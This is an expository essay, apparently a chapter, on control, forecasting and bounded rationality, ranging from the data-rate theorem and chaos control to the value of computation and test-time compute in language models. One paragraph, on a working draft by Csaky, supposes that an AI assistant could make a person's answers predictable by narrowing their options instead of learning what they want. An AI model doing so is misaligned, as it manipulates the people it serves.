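Many people can keep a broomstick up for minutes all the same, because they look at it and correct. If they do this four times a second, a mistake in judging the lean grows only about 2.4-fold before the next correction. In general, an error grows by a factor of e^(λτ) before it is corrected, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and τ is the time from one look until the resulting correction takes effect. The agent needs a forecast that is good enough for the time τ, however long the whole task lasts. (τ includes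 the time it takes to look, decide and move, because the stick keeps falling meanwhile.)

### Enough different responses

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby stated a basic condition for control called the law of requisite variety. It relates the number of different disturbances to the number of different responses a controller has. If the controller responds the same way to two disturbances that need different responses, at least one outcome will be wrong.

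Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the controller's responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so we can measure it in bits. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without any response.

Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather, each needing its own vent setting. If the vents have only two settings, at least four different temperatures will result, since 3 bits of variation in the weather minus 1 bit of control leaves 2 bits of variation in temperature. Eight settings could be enough to hold a single temperature. Fewer would be needed if thick walls made some kinds of weather affect the greenhouse in the same way.

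A popular version of the law omits K and claims that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version and gives a bacterium as a counterexample. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

The law also doesn't account for whether the controller knows which response to use. For example, a gardener who has eight vent settings but doesn't know the weather will do badly.

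### What an observation is worth to a controller

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd added the controller's knowledge in 2000. Let X be the state of a system and C the action that the controller chooses. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy the controller removes from the system with feedback. ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing the state, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the chosen action. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

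Their example is a system with two states, such as a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. Without looking, it can't remove any uncertainty, because a random switch is just as random after a flip. If the controller looks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can flip the switch only if it is on. The switch then always ends up off, which removes exactly 1 bit of uncertainty.

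Suppose the controller's sensor is right only 85% of the time, so an observation carries 0.39 bits, like a growl in the tiger problem. If the controller acts as if the observation is correct, the switch ends up off with probability 0.85. This reduces the switch's entropy by 0.39 bits, again the most the bound allows.

If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, a button that always turns it off removes that one bit of uncertainty without any observation. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* classifies actions by how they affect uncertainty. Actions that merge several states into one can lower it without observation, actions that only rearrange the states leave it unchanged, and unreliable actions can raise it.

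The bound holds if ΔH_open is the most uncertainty that blind action can remove from any starting distribution, including the narrower ones that an observation produces. Suppose a marble is under one of four cups with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One action moves the marble from cup 2 to cup 1 and leaves it in place if it is under any other cup. Another moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Taken blindly, either action removes half a bit. A controller that knows whether the marble is under cups 1 and 2 or cups 3 and 4 has observed 1 bit and can always move it to cup 1, which removes 2 bits. If ΔH_open were only the half bit removed from the initial distribution, the bound would be 1.5 bits, which is too low. But when the marble is equally likely to be under cup 1 or 2, the first action removes 1 bit, which is the most either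 action can remove from any distribution. ΔH_open is therefore 1 bit, and the bound is 2 bits.

A controller can remove uncertainty without reaching its goal, since it could also make sure that the switch is always on. In *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, Bania (2019) shows that mutual information also limits how far feedback can lower the expected cost. In his simplest example, a controller makes one noisy measurement of a position and one correction towards zero. Each bit it observes can at most halve the typical error, which divides the mean squared error by four.

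### How many messages does a controller need?

If errors grow by half at every step and each bit can at most halve them, a controller needs log₂ 1.5 bits per step, about 0.58, just to keep up. This equals the rate at which an uncontrolled forecast loses information. The data-rate theorem makes the condition precise. In its simplest form it concerns a single number x that changes as

x′ = ax + noise − control

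with a at least 1. The controller doesn't see x. At each step a sensor sends it one of M possible messages. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest M that can keep x from running away is ⌊a⌋ + 1, the smallest whole number greater than a.

The reason is easiest to see when the noise is small. The M messages divide the range of possible values of x into M parts, and the controller learns which part x is in. The system then stretches that part by a factor of a. If M is greater than a, the stretched part is still smaller than the original range, and the controller can move it back to the middle. Otherwise, the range grows. The controller therefore needs four messages when a is 3.7 and two when a is 1.5.

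Two messages are enough to report whether x is positive or negative. Say that a = 1.5, that the noise is never greater than 1 in either direction, and that x starts somewhere between −10 and 10. The controller works like this:

1. The sensor reports that x is positive, so x is between 0 and 10.
2. Without control, x would move to somewhere between 0 and 15. The controller subtracts 7.5, which makes the range −7.5 to 7.5.
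3. The noise adds at most 1 in either direction, so x is now between −8.5 and 8.5.
4. The controller repeats this with 8.5 in place of 10. (If x is negative, it adds instead of subtracting.)

If the controller knows that x is within C of zero, the next bound is

C′ = (a/2) C + 1 = 0.75 C + 1

The bound starts at 10, falls to 8.5, 7.4, 6.5, 5.9 and 5.4 over the next five steps, and reaches 4.02 after 20 steps. It approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4, and Kostina and colleagues note that no controller with the same number of messages can guarantee a bound below 4.

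Without control, even someone who knows x exactly can predict its value ten steps ahead only to within 113, because noise could move it that far in either direction. The controller only ever learns the sign of x, but it can be sure that x will be within about 4 of zero a million steps from now.

This guarantee depends on the noise staying within its limit. Once the bound has settled at 4, the controller adds or subtracts 3 each time. If a single shock above the limit pushes x to 10, the next values are about 12, 15 and 19.5. The corrections remain far too small because the controller receives only the sign of x, not its size.

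Kostina and colleagues solved this problem without sending more bits. At scheduled times, the sensor uses its bit to report whether x is still within the bound, instead of the sign of x. If x is outside, the controller stops acting and repeatedly multiplies the bound by a large constant until the sensor reports that x is inside it again. The controller then resumes the ordinary corrections. It has to store the schedule to decode each bit. x can still become large, but this happens rarely enough that its average size stays finite.

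Earlier work had shown that ⌊a⌋ + 2 messages are enough for bell-curve noise. Many real systems have a between 1 and 2, so for them the result meant that three messages are enough. A single bit can distinguish only two messages, so nobody knew whether one bit per step could stabilize these systems.

In a system with several variables, only the directions in which errors grow add to the information rate a controller needs. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) gives the minimum rate for linear systems as the sum of log₂|λ| over all growth factors λ with |λ| > 1. If errors triple at each step in one direction, grow by half in another, and shrink in a hundred more, the minimum is about 2.2 bits per step. A controller can therefore need little information even when the system is very complicated. For nonlinear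 systems, the necessary rate also depends on where the system spends its time, because errors grow faster in some places than in others.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that a controller can hold a chaotic system near a chosen state with very small nudges. Touchette and Lloyd describe this method for the logistic map, x′ = rx(1 − x). The sequence of values is chaotic when r is 3.9 or 4.

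If x were exactly x* = 0.7436, it would stay there forever. But any small distance from x* grows about 1.9-fold at each step, so x never stays. The controller waits until x comes close to x*, then changes r slightly, in proportion to the distance.

Suppose x is 0.7536, which is 0.01 too high. If the controller does nothing, the next value is about 0.019 too low. If it raises r from 3.9 to 4.0 for one step, the next value is only 0.0009 too low. A second nudge to r, about a tenth as large, brings x within 0.00001 of the target. After that, the nudges only have to cancel any noise.

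The method needs very little information. Near x*, deviations grow 1.9-fold per step, so by the data-rate theorem the controller needs 0.93 bits per step, and one of two possible messages at each step would be enough. The controller must still measure x, because changing r without regard to x would only add to the disorder.

Small nudges can hold a system only at a state where it could almost stay by itself. To keep x at 0.5, the controller would have to hold r at 2, which is a large change to the system and not a small nudge. The controller may also have to wait a long time before the system comes close enough to the target for small nudges to work.

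This kind of control works outside simulations. William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used it in 1990 on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a changing magnetic field. A few years earlier, NASA had used little fuel to send an old spacecraft to a comet by making small course changes where the pull of the Earth and the moon would magnify them.

### Steering the weather in simulations

Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried this idea in 2022 on Lorenz's best-known chaotic system, which has three variables and a path shaped like the two wings of a butterfly. The path switches between the wings at irregular times. One run of the equations stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy observations of that run and used them to start several forecasts with the same equations. Whenever a forecast showed a switch to the other wing, the controller applied a small push to the run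 standing in for nature.

This kept the system in one wing. With longer forecasts, the pushes could be less than 3% as large as the typical observation error. In 2023, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a similar method to make extreme events rarer in a 40-variable model of weather around a circle of latitude.

So far, this way of steering the weather has worked only in simulations, where the controller made its forecasts with exactly the right equations and could change the variables directly.

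Longer forecasts helped because a weak push needs time to grow. By the horizon formula, a push of size u grows to a useful size Δ in a time (1/λ) ln(Δ/u). The agent must be able to forecast at least that far to tell which direction to push. A single push therefore has to be roughly as large as the error in the agent's estimate of the state. Miyoshi and Sun's controller probably worked with smaller pushes because it combined many observations and pushed repeatedly.

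No one could find the right place for a butterfly to prevent a hurricane, because the effect of so small a push becomes large only long after the forecast has failed. Such a place may exist, as people sometimes argue from the idea that a butterfly can cause a hurricane.

Large enough pushes take a lot of energy. Warming the lowest kilometre of air by one degree over a square 1,000 km wide takes about as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in four days. Weather control would need actions that release energy already in the air, as cloud seeding does when it makes supercooled droplets freeze.

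### Learning a hidden state or overwriting it

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, distinguishes two ways an agent can make a correct prediction. The agent can identify the hidden state, or it can overwrite that state with one it chooses and predict the new state. For example, a person can know that a lamp is off because they looked, or because they just pressed "off".

An agent can have either knowledge or control without the other. Csaky constructs one world in which an agent sees everything but can change nothing, and another in which it controls part of the world but learns nothing about the hidden state. In a further example, the agent's memory holds no information about the earlier state, but it predicts the outcome perfectly because it has made the outcome the same whatever that state was.

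Let Q be the hidden state at the start, V what the agent has to predict at the end, and M its memory at that time. If it can predict V perfectly, then

I(Q; M) ≥ I(Q; V)

To predict the outcome, the agent needs at least as much information about the original state as the outcome retains. For example, suppose ten switches start in random positions. If the agent can turn seven of them off without looking but can't touch the other three, it needs only 3 bits of information about the original positions to predict all ten final positions. If it can't touch any, it needs 10 bits. The bound follows from the data processing inequality.

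To identify n bits, an agent needs at least n bits of memory. To set n bits to any pattern it chooses, it needs at least n bits of choice among its actions. Resetting them to one fixed pattern requires much less choice, because a single command can set a million bits to zero.

A good record of predictions can therefore be weak evidence of understanding. Csaky tested this in a small computed example with four hidden bits, where the agent could either inspect the bits or overwrite the thing it would later have to predict. Both options led to perfect predictions, and a planner that optimized only for prediction could choose to overwrite. After overwriting, it succeeded one time in 16 at another task that required the hidden bits, the same rate as guessing. Csaky suggests that an AI assistant could similarly make a person's next answer predictable by offering them a narrow set of options, instead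 of working out what they want.

### Can control replace long forecasts?

An agent that can't predict what will happen can sometimes still plan a strategy that performs consistently well, as the one-bit controller shows. Heninger concluded the opposite from his pinball calculation, in an argument about the limits of superintelligent AI. Critics objected that speed, accurate prediction and strong actions can substitute for one another. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins every game of rock-paper-scissors without any theory of its opponent, because a fast camera sees which shape the person's hand is forming and the robot makes the winning one.

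Heninger is right about a ball that nobody can touch while it is between the disks. But if a player could push the ball after every bounce, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, it would typically reach the next disk within a millimetre or so of where the player wanted it, even after a thousand bounces. The dispute is about whether the player can act on the ball, which the mathematics of chaos can't settle. An agent that can't act on the cause of a problem may still be able to act on its effects. For example, governments can't steer hurricanes, but they can discourage people from building houses on exposed coasts.

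Economists have studied how much short forecasts can replace long ones. In the model of Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, a decision-maker chooses a number X in each period, and the best choice θ changes over time. The loss in a period is

½ (X − θ)² + ½ α (change in X)²

so the decision-maker pays for being badly adapted and also for adjusting. In every period it receives new forecasts of θ for all future periods, and the accuracy of a forecast depends on how far ahead it looks.

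If adjusting costs nothing (α = 0), forecasts of the distant future are worthless, because the decision-maker can wait until that future is near and adjust then. If adjusting is costly, early warning has some value because it allows the decision-maker to adjust gradually. Changing X by 10 all at once costs 50α, while ten changes of 1 cost 5α in total, though the decision-maker is less well adapted along the way.

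Millner and Heyen find that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when adjustment is costly and the decision-maker cares a lot about a very uncertain distant future. A government that can change payroll taxes as it goes along doesn't need to know its population in 2070 to run a pension system. The American Economic Association's summary of the paper draws a similar conclusion about local adaptation to climate change. One-off decisions with a fixed delay are an exception. For example, a farmer who has planted one crop can't switch to another in July.

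Some people who cite the model overstate what it covers. Its decision-maker adapts to the world but cannot influence θ, so the result covers adjusting to events but not controlling them. The model also assumes that learning about one period reveals nothing about the others. This lets Millner and Heyen vary the accuracy at each range separately, but it is rarely true of real forecasts.

### Where feedback fails

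Delay can turn a good correction into a harmful one. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too hot and the person corrects the whole error they feel at each step. If the water responds at once, the error is gone after one step. If what they feel is one step old, the error goes 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating. If it is two steps old, the swings grow, first to −20 and then to +40. The person can prevent these swings by making smaller corrections, or by allowing for corrections whose effect they haven't felt yet, which is a short forecast.

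In an unstable system, delayed measurements limit how well even the best controller can do. Take x with a = 1.5 and noise of at most 1 again, but give the controller exact measurements instead of a single bit. If they arrive immediately, it can keep x within 1 of zero. If they are two steps old, it can only guarantee to keep x within 4.75, and if they are ten steps old, within 171. Kostina and colleagues show that the data-rate theorem still holds with a constant delay, but the theorem guarantees only that x won't grow without limit, and a bound of 171 may be useless.

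If a controller's actions are too weak, it can lose control of x even when it knows x exactly. Suppose it can't subtract more than 3 at each step. If x reaches 7, the next value is about 7.5 and the one after that about 8.25. Above 6, x keeps growing unless the noise happens to lower it.

Feedback also can't correct errors that the agent doesn't observe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the reactor, so they watched the level in a connected tank. When that level rose, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Csaky states more generally that an agent can't guarantee success if two situations look the same to it and no course of action works in both. A hidden variable doesn't cause this problem if it settles down by itself.

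The agent also has to survive its mistakes long enough to correct them. Bania gives an example in which x starts at 1 and the agent wants it to be 0 after two moves. Each move u adds either u or −u to x. The sign is the same for both moves, but the agent doesn't know which it is. It can find out by making a small first move, say u = 0.1. If x rises to 1.1, the sign is positive, and if x falls to 0.9, the sign is negative. Either way, the agent can then choose a second move that takes x exactly to 0.

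If the agent has only one move and both signs are equally likely, the expected value of x² after a move u is 1 + u², so the agent can't do better than leave x unchanged. It knows as much about the system as before and has lost only the chance to try a move and observe the result.

If some values of x are fatal, a small probe may still be safe, but its effect must be large enough for the agent to detect above the noise. If no probe is both safe and detectable, the agent has to learn another way, such as practising on a model, which works only as far as the model resembles the real system.

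A task that happens only once can still allow many corrections. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, its radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so engineers on the ground couldn't help. The spacecraft's own computer measured its height and speed and adjusted the engines many times a second. An earlier probe, Mars Polar Lander, also steered itself, and was lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software had registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

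## Deciding how much to think

Someone balancing a broomstick can't stop to work out the best correction, because the stick keeps falling while they think. Most thinking uses time, money or electricity. An agent that takes this into account can treat a calculation as one more action and decide whether it is worth doing.

### Stopping at good enough

Economists used to assume a decision-maker who knows every option and can calculate the value of each. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) proposed a procedure a real person could follow, which is to examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. He later called this satisficing.

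An agent's aspiration level is the minimum it accepts as good enough. Simon suggests that this level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so that a search eventually succeeds. A more persistent agent looks for new kinds of options before it lowers its aspiration level.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of choosing. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences. He instead looked for a clearly won position and then checked whether the opponent could avoid it. In the two positions he tested, this left fewer than 100 sequences to examine. This method works only if enough of the winning positions are easy to recognise.

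His other example is a person selling a house, who gets offers day by day and must accept or refuse each day's before seeing the next. Simon shows that the best price to hold out for equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. Suppose the best offer each day is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day the seller has to take the best offer, which averages $15,000, so on the day before they should accept anything above $15,000. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect $16,250 on average, so the day before that they should hold out for $16,250.

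If the seller has no deadline but each day of waiting costs $200, the seller should hold out for $18,000. One offer in five beats that price, by $1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting another day is $200, which equals the cost. If waiting costs $800 a day, the best aspiration level drops to $16,000.

These calculations need the probabilities of all future offers, which few sellers know. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers, without calculating any probabilities. Simon thought this method was good enough for a wide range of practical decisions.

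### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent can have 10 for certain or take a gamble that yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the agent should take the 10. Suppose also that a calculation would reveal how the gamble turns out. Half the time the agent would learn that the gamble yields 16 and take it, and otherwise the agent would take the 10, for an average of 13. The calculation adds 3 on average, so it is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

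In general,

value of computation = E[ max over a of U(a), given the result ] − max over a of E[U(a)] − cost

where U(a) is the payoff from action a. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of reasoning on this formula around 1990.

A calculation has no value unless it could change the decision. For example, an agent might choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay 16 or 0. If its calculation predicts the gamble's outcome correctly 75% of the time, the gamble is worth 12 after a favourable result and 4 after an unfavourable one. The agent gambles only after a favourable result, which raises its expected payoff from 10 to 11, so the calculation is worth 1. At 60% accuracy, the gamble is worth only 9.6 after a favourable result, so the agent takes the 10 whatever the result and the calculation is worth nothing.

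Two such calculations can still be worth something together. Suppose each is 60% reliable and their errors are independent. If both come out favourable, the gamble is worth about 11.1, so doing both calculations adds about 0.28 on average. An agent that considers only the benefit of the next calculation would do neither.

The formula is the same as for the value of an observation, such as listening for another growl in the tiger problem. But an ideal reasoner would sometimes pay for a growl and never for a calculation, since it would already know every result. A bounded agent needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done. (Logical induction supplies such probabilities in theory.)

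### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a calculation is itself a calculation. Suppose the calculation in the example lowers the agent's payoff by 2 but still leaves it 1 better off overall. If working this out lowers the payoff by another 1.5, the agent ends up worse off than if it had simply taken the 10. It could first work out whether to evaluate the calculation at all, but that would take a third calculation, and so on without end.

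Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare several standards of rationality that work poorly when computation takes time. One requires only that an agent eventually return the right answer, which a chess program can do while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long. Another requires the agent to choose the best possible series of calculations for each decision, which they point out is often harder than the decision itself.

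Their alternative is bounded optimality, which evaluates programs instead of decisions. Let M be the agent's machine and E the set of environments it may face. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max of V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

where V is the expected value of everything the agent does when it runs l on M. Some programs think for a fixed time, and others estimate whether more thought will pay. The score already includes whatever each loses by thinking too long or too little. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (a number with about 20 million digits), so at least one of them scores highest. This ends the regress, because the agent only has to run that program and doesn't have to justify how it divides its time.

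Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple machine that runs fixed methods one after another. When time runs out, it acts on the answer from the best method it has finished. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by c, the machine should run only the method with the highest q − ct, where q is the quality of its answer and t its running time.

Suppose a quick method takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9. If each second subtracts 0.05 from the answer's value, the slow method is better (0.60 against 0.45), but at 0.10 per second the quick one is better (0.40 against 0.30). If the only constraint is a known deadline of eight seconds, the machine should run only the slow method. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the quick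 method alone scores 0.45 on average and the slow one alone 0.36, while running the quick one and then the slow one scores 0.57.

They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at irregular times. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

### Who pays for finding the program?

Finding the best program for a problem may be much harder than solving the problem itself. A short calculation finds the best program for the simple machine above, but Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer machines. Trying every program is as infeasible there as it was for AIXItl.

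The usual reply is that a designer, evolution or a training process can do this computation in advance, by searching once for a good program that the agent then uses many times. If the search takes a million hours of computing and the program saves one second per decision, the time saved equals the search time after 3.6 billion decisions. A widely used AI system could make that many.

This answers the objection only in part. Evolution and training are also limited, so they find good programs rather than the best one. The work done in advance also helps only if the agent's later decisions resemble those that shaped its program. Russell and Subramanian place the learning outside the agent and note that an agent that learns while it acts may have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete. Bounded optimality is more useful for comparing programs than for finding them.

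They also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They show that an agent that doesn't know its deadline can make up for this with a machine at most four times as fast, if it can tell when the deadline has arrived. The agent runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps its best answer. Suppose the deadline comes after five seconds. A machine four times as fast has by then done 20 seconds' worth of work, which is enough to finish the first four programs (15 seconds). The last of these had eight seconds, more than the five available to a program written for the true deadline.

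### Charging for information

Two well-known models put a price on information instead of time. The economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention in 2003 to explain why people respond slowly and imperfectly to news that is freely available. His decision-makers can take in only a limited number of bits. In a common version they pay a price λ per bit, and choose what to notice so as to maximize

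E[U(S, A)] − λ I(S; A)

where S is the state, A the action and I(S; A) the mutual information between them.

In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and the gamble, suppose each bit of attention reduces the agent's payoff by 3. Learning the outcome for certain takes 1 bit and adds 3 to the average payoff, so it gains nothing overall. The agent does best with about 0.37 bits, which lead it to accept the gamble 72% of the time when it would pay 16 and 6% of the time when it would pay nothing. These better choices add 1.86 to the average payoff, and the attention subtracts 1.12. The agent should take the sure 10 without learning anything about the gamble only if each bit reduces the payoff by more than about 10.6.

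Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun start instead from what the agent would do by default. Their *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) treats a decision as a trade-off between the utility of an action and the resources spent on finding it. If p₀(a) is the probability of choosing action a by default, the agent chooses it with probability

p(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) ÷ Σ p₀(b) e^(βU(b)), summed over all actions b

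*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes an agent that maximizes expected utility minus an information penalty, which grows as the agent's choice probabilities move away from their defaults. The larger the parameter β, the less a given change is penalized. At β = 0 the agent keeps its default probabilities, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action.

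Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 8, and by default the agent picks each half the time. At β = 0.1 it chooses the better one 55% of the time, and at β = 3 more than 99% of the time. If the agent instead picks the worse option nine times out of ten by default, these figures fall to 12% and 98%.

An agent can follow this rule by a kind of satisficing. It considers whatever option comes to mind by habit, always accepts it if it is worth 10, accepts it with probability e^(−2β) if it is worth 8, and otherwise tries again. A higher β makes the search longer. With the bad habit, the agent considers about 1.2 options on average at β = 0.1 and about 10 at β = 3.

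Neither model counts computing steps. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, naming the best one takes fewer than 5 bits, but finding it may take a huge amount of calculation. Similarly, the encrypted messages discussed earlier contain information that an ordinary computer can't extract. The models are therefore better suited to attention and habit than to long calculations.

### Can simple rules beat calculation?

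In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a research programme called resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a problem that the mind has to solve and the operations available to it, works out the best way to use those operations given the time and computation they take, and compares the result with what people do.

Their work on anchoring is an example. People who estimate a number by adjusting a first guess typically stop too soon. Suppose the first guess is wrong by 16, each adjustment halves the error, and an adjustment is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 1.5. The first three adjustments reduce the error by 8, 4 and 2, but a fourth would reduce it by only 1. The best policy is to stop after three, which leaves an error of 2 in the direction of the first guess that looks like a bias.

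The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be more accurate than fuller calculation, even when calculation takes no time or effort. A person using one of his rules, take-the-best, guesses which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, and stopping at the first clue that favours one of them. In a comparison his group published in 1999, covering 20 prediction problems, take-the-best was right about 71% of the time on new cases. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, was right about 68% of the time, although it had fitted the original data better.

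Ignoring information can improve predictions because a formula with many adjustable numbers also fits random variation in its data. Suppose a simple rule is always off by 2, so its squared error is 4. A flexible formula fitted to n past cases has no systematic error, but its random error has an average square of 100/n. The simple rule is therefore more accurate when there are fewer than 25 cases. Investment decisions can require far more data before the flexible method is better. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated in 2009 that an investor with 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data before the standard optimizing method outperformed splitting the money equally.

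Gigerenzer is right to favor simple rules where data are scarce, the world keeps changing, and nobody knows how to correct for this. But his examples are evidence only against particular formulas. An agent with accurate probabilities for how the world works, including how misleading a small sample can be, would do at least as well on average with more calculation, and might well end up choosing the simple rule. Where the rules are known and the agent can check its work, as in chess or theorem proving, extra calculation usually helps, and the relevant question is when to stop, which is what Lieder and Griffiths ask.

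Gigerenzer also objects that resource-rational analysis brings back the optimizer Simon wanted to get rid of. Simon did write that people generally don't know how much time and effort their own searches take. However, the researcher does the optimizing in these models, and the person only needs a habit that evolution or experience has made efficient. A more serious worry is that almost any mistake looks optimal if the researcher can choose afterwards how much time and effort to assume that thinking takes. The explanation is convincing only when researchers measure the time and effort separately, for instance by timing how long people take over each step.

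### What AI systems gain from thinking longer

A trained language model can vary how much computation it spends on each question by changing the length of its reasoning or the number of times it answers. Developers call this computation inference compute. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) says that answers generally improve as the reasoning budget grows, and describes methods that save computation by stopping once a model's answer has settled.

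How much repeated attempts help depends on whether there is a way to recognise a right answer. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and a program can check its answers, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 65% of the time. Without a checker, a common method is to take the majority answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote among three attempts is right 65% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

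Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the value of computation to majority voting. For each question x they choose the number of attempts b that maximizes

Acc(x, b) − λ C(b)

where Acc is the expected accuracy, C the cost and λ a price that they raise until the average cost fits the budget. Easy questions get one attempt and so do hopeless ones, because more attempts wouldn't change the result. The extra attempts go to the questions in between.

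Finding the best b for a question means answering it many times, which uses the computation that choosing b was meant to save. Zhai and colleagues therefore found the best b in advance for a set of mathematics questions, then trained a small program to predict it from features such as a question's length. Running that program adds less than 1% to the computation needed to answer. With an average of three attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3 got 57.5% of competition questions right, compared with 53.4% when the attempts were assigned at random and 58.6% with the best b for every question. On easier questions, the model was right 94.6% of the time with one attempt, so extra attempts could improve its score only a little. Each test used only 200 questions.

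Without guidance, language models seem to divide their effort badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams whose questions had different point values and shared one reasoning budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent most of the budget on the early ones. In 20-question exams, the effort spent on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. Five of the models did substantial work on about 80% of the questions in a five-question exam and 40% in a 20-question exam. Telling the models to plan spread the effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the valuable questions.

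None of the seven was among the strongest models of 2026, and training can improve this skill. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and to skip those not worth attempting, which raised their scores under tight budgets. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On a set of primary-school problems, it used 76% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model writes). Both methods use computation in advance, during training, to improve decisions about how long to think, as a designer does in the reply to the objection about bounded optimality.

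### Unsolved problems at $300 each

The research group Epoch AI tested what AI models could solve on a fixed budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

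A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, for $218 and $247. The other four models settled none. The budget also had to cover translating the argument into Lean, and the translation can be much longer than the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

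Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it settled five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, while the original run cost roughly $20,000. Two of the new solutions came in only one of three attempts, and four successful attempts cost more than $300. They conclude that spending more leads to more solutions.

That seems right, but the extra results were expensive. The original run cost about $10,000 per solution, and the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in total, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that failed or never finished. Much of the value would therefore come from knowing which problems to attempt. Some of the extra money also went on solving the same conjectures again, so a better plan could have found five for less money. Zvi Mowshowitz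 similarly argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the $2,000 quoted for those results should include the cost of failed attempts.

More attempts by the same model may add little on the hardest problems. Astra completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, Astra should have settled more than half of these conjectures. Epoch AI had found something similar with GPT-5, an older model, on a different set of mathematics problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve with 100 more attempts.

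But a model's failures are weak evidence of what the next model can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra had repeatedly failed on 56 of the 68, so at least five of the 17 must be among those.

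## Predicting other agents and oneself

People often change their behavior when they learn what others expect them to do, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives elections and the stock market as examples. Published forecasts influence who votes, and investors trade on one another's predictions. Anyone who publishes a forecast of such agents' behavior must also account for the forecast's effect on it.

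### An agent that does the opposite

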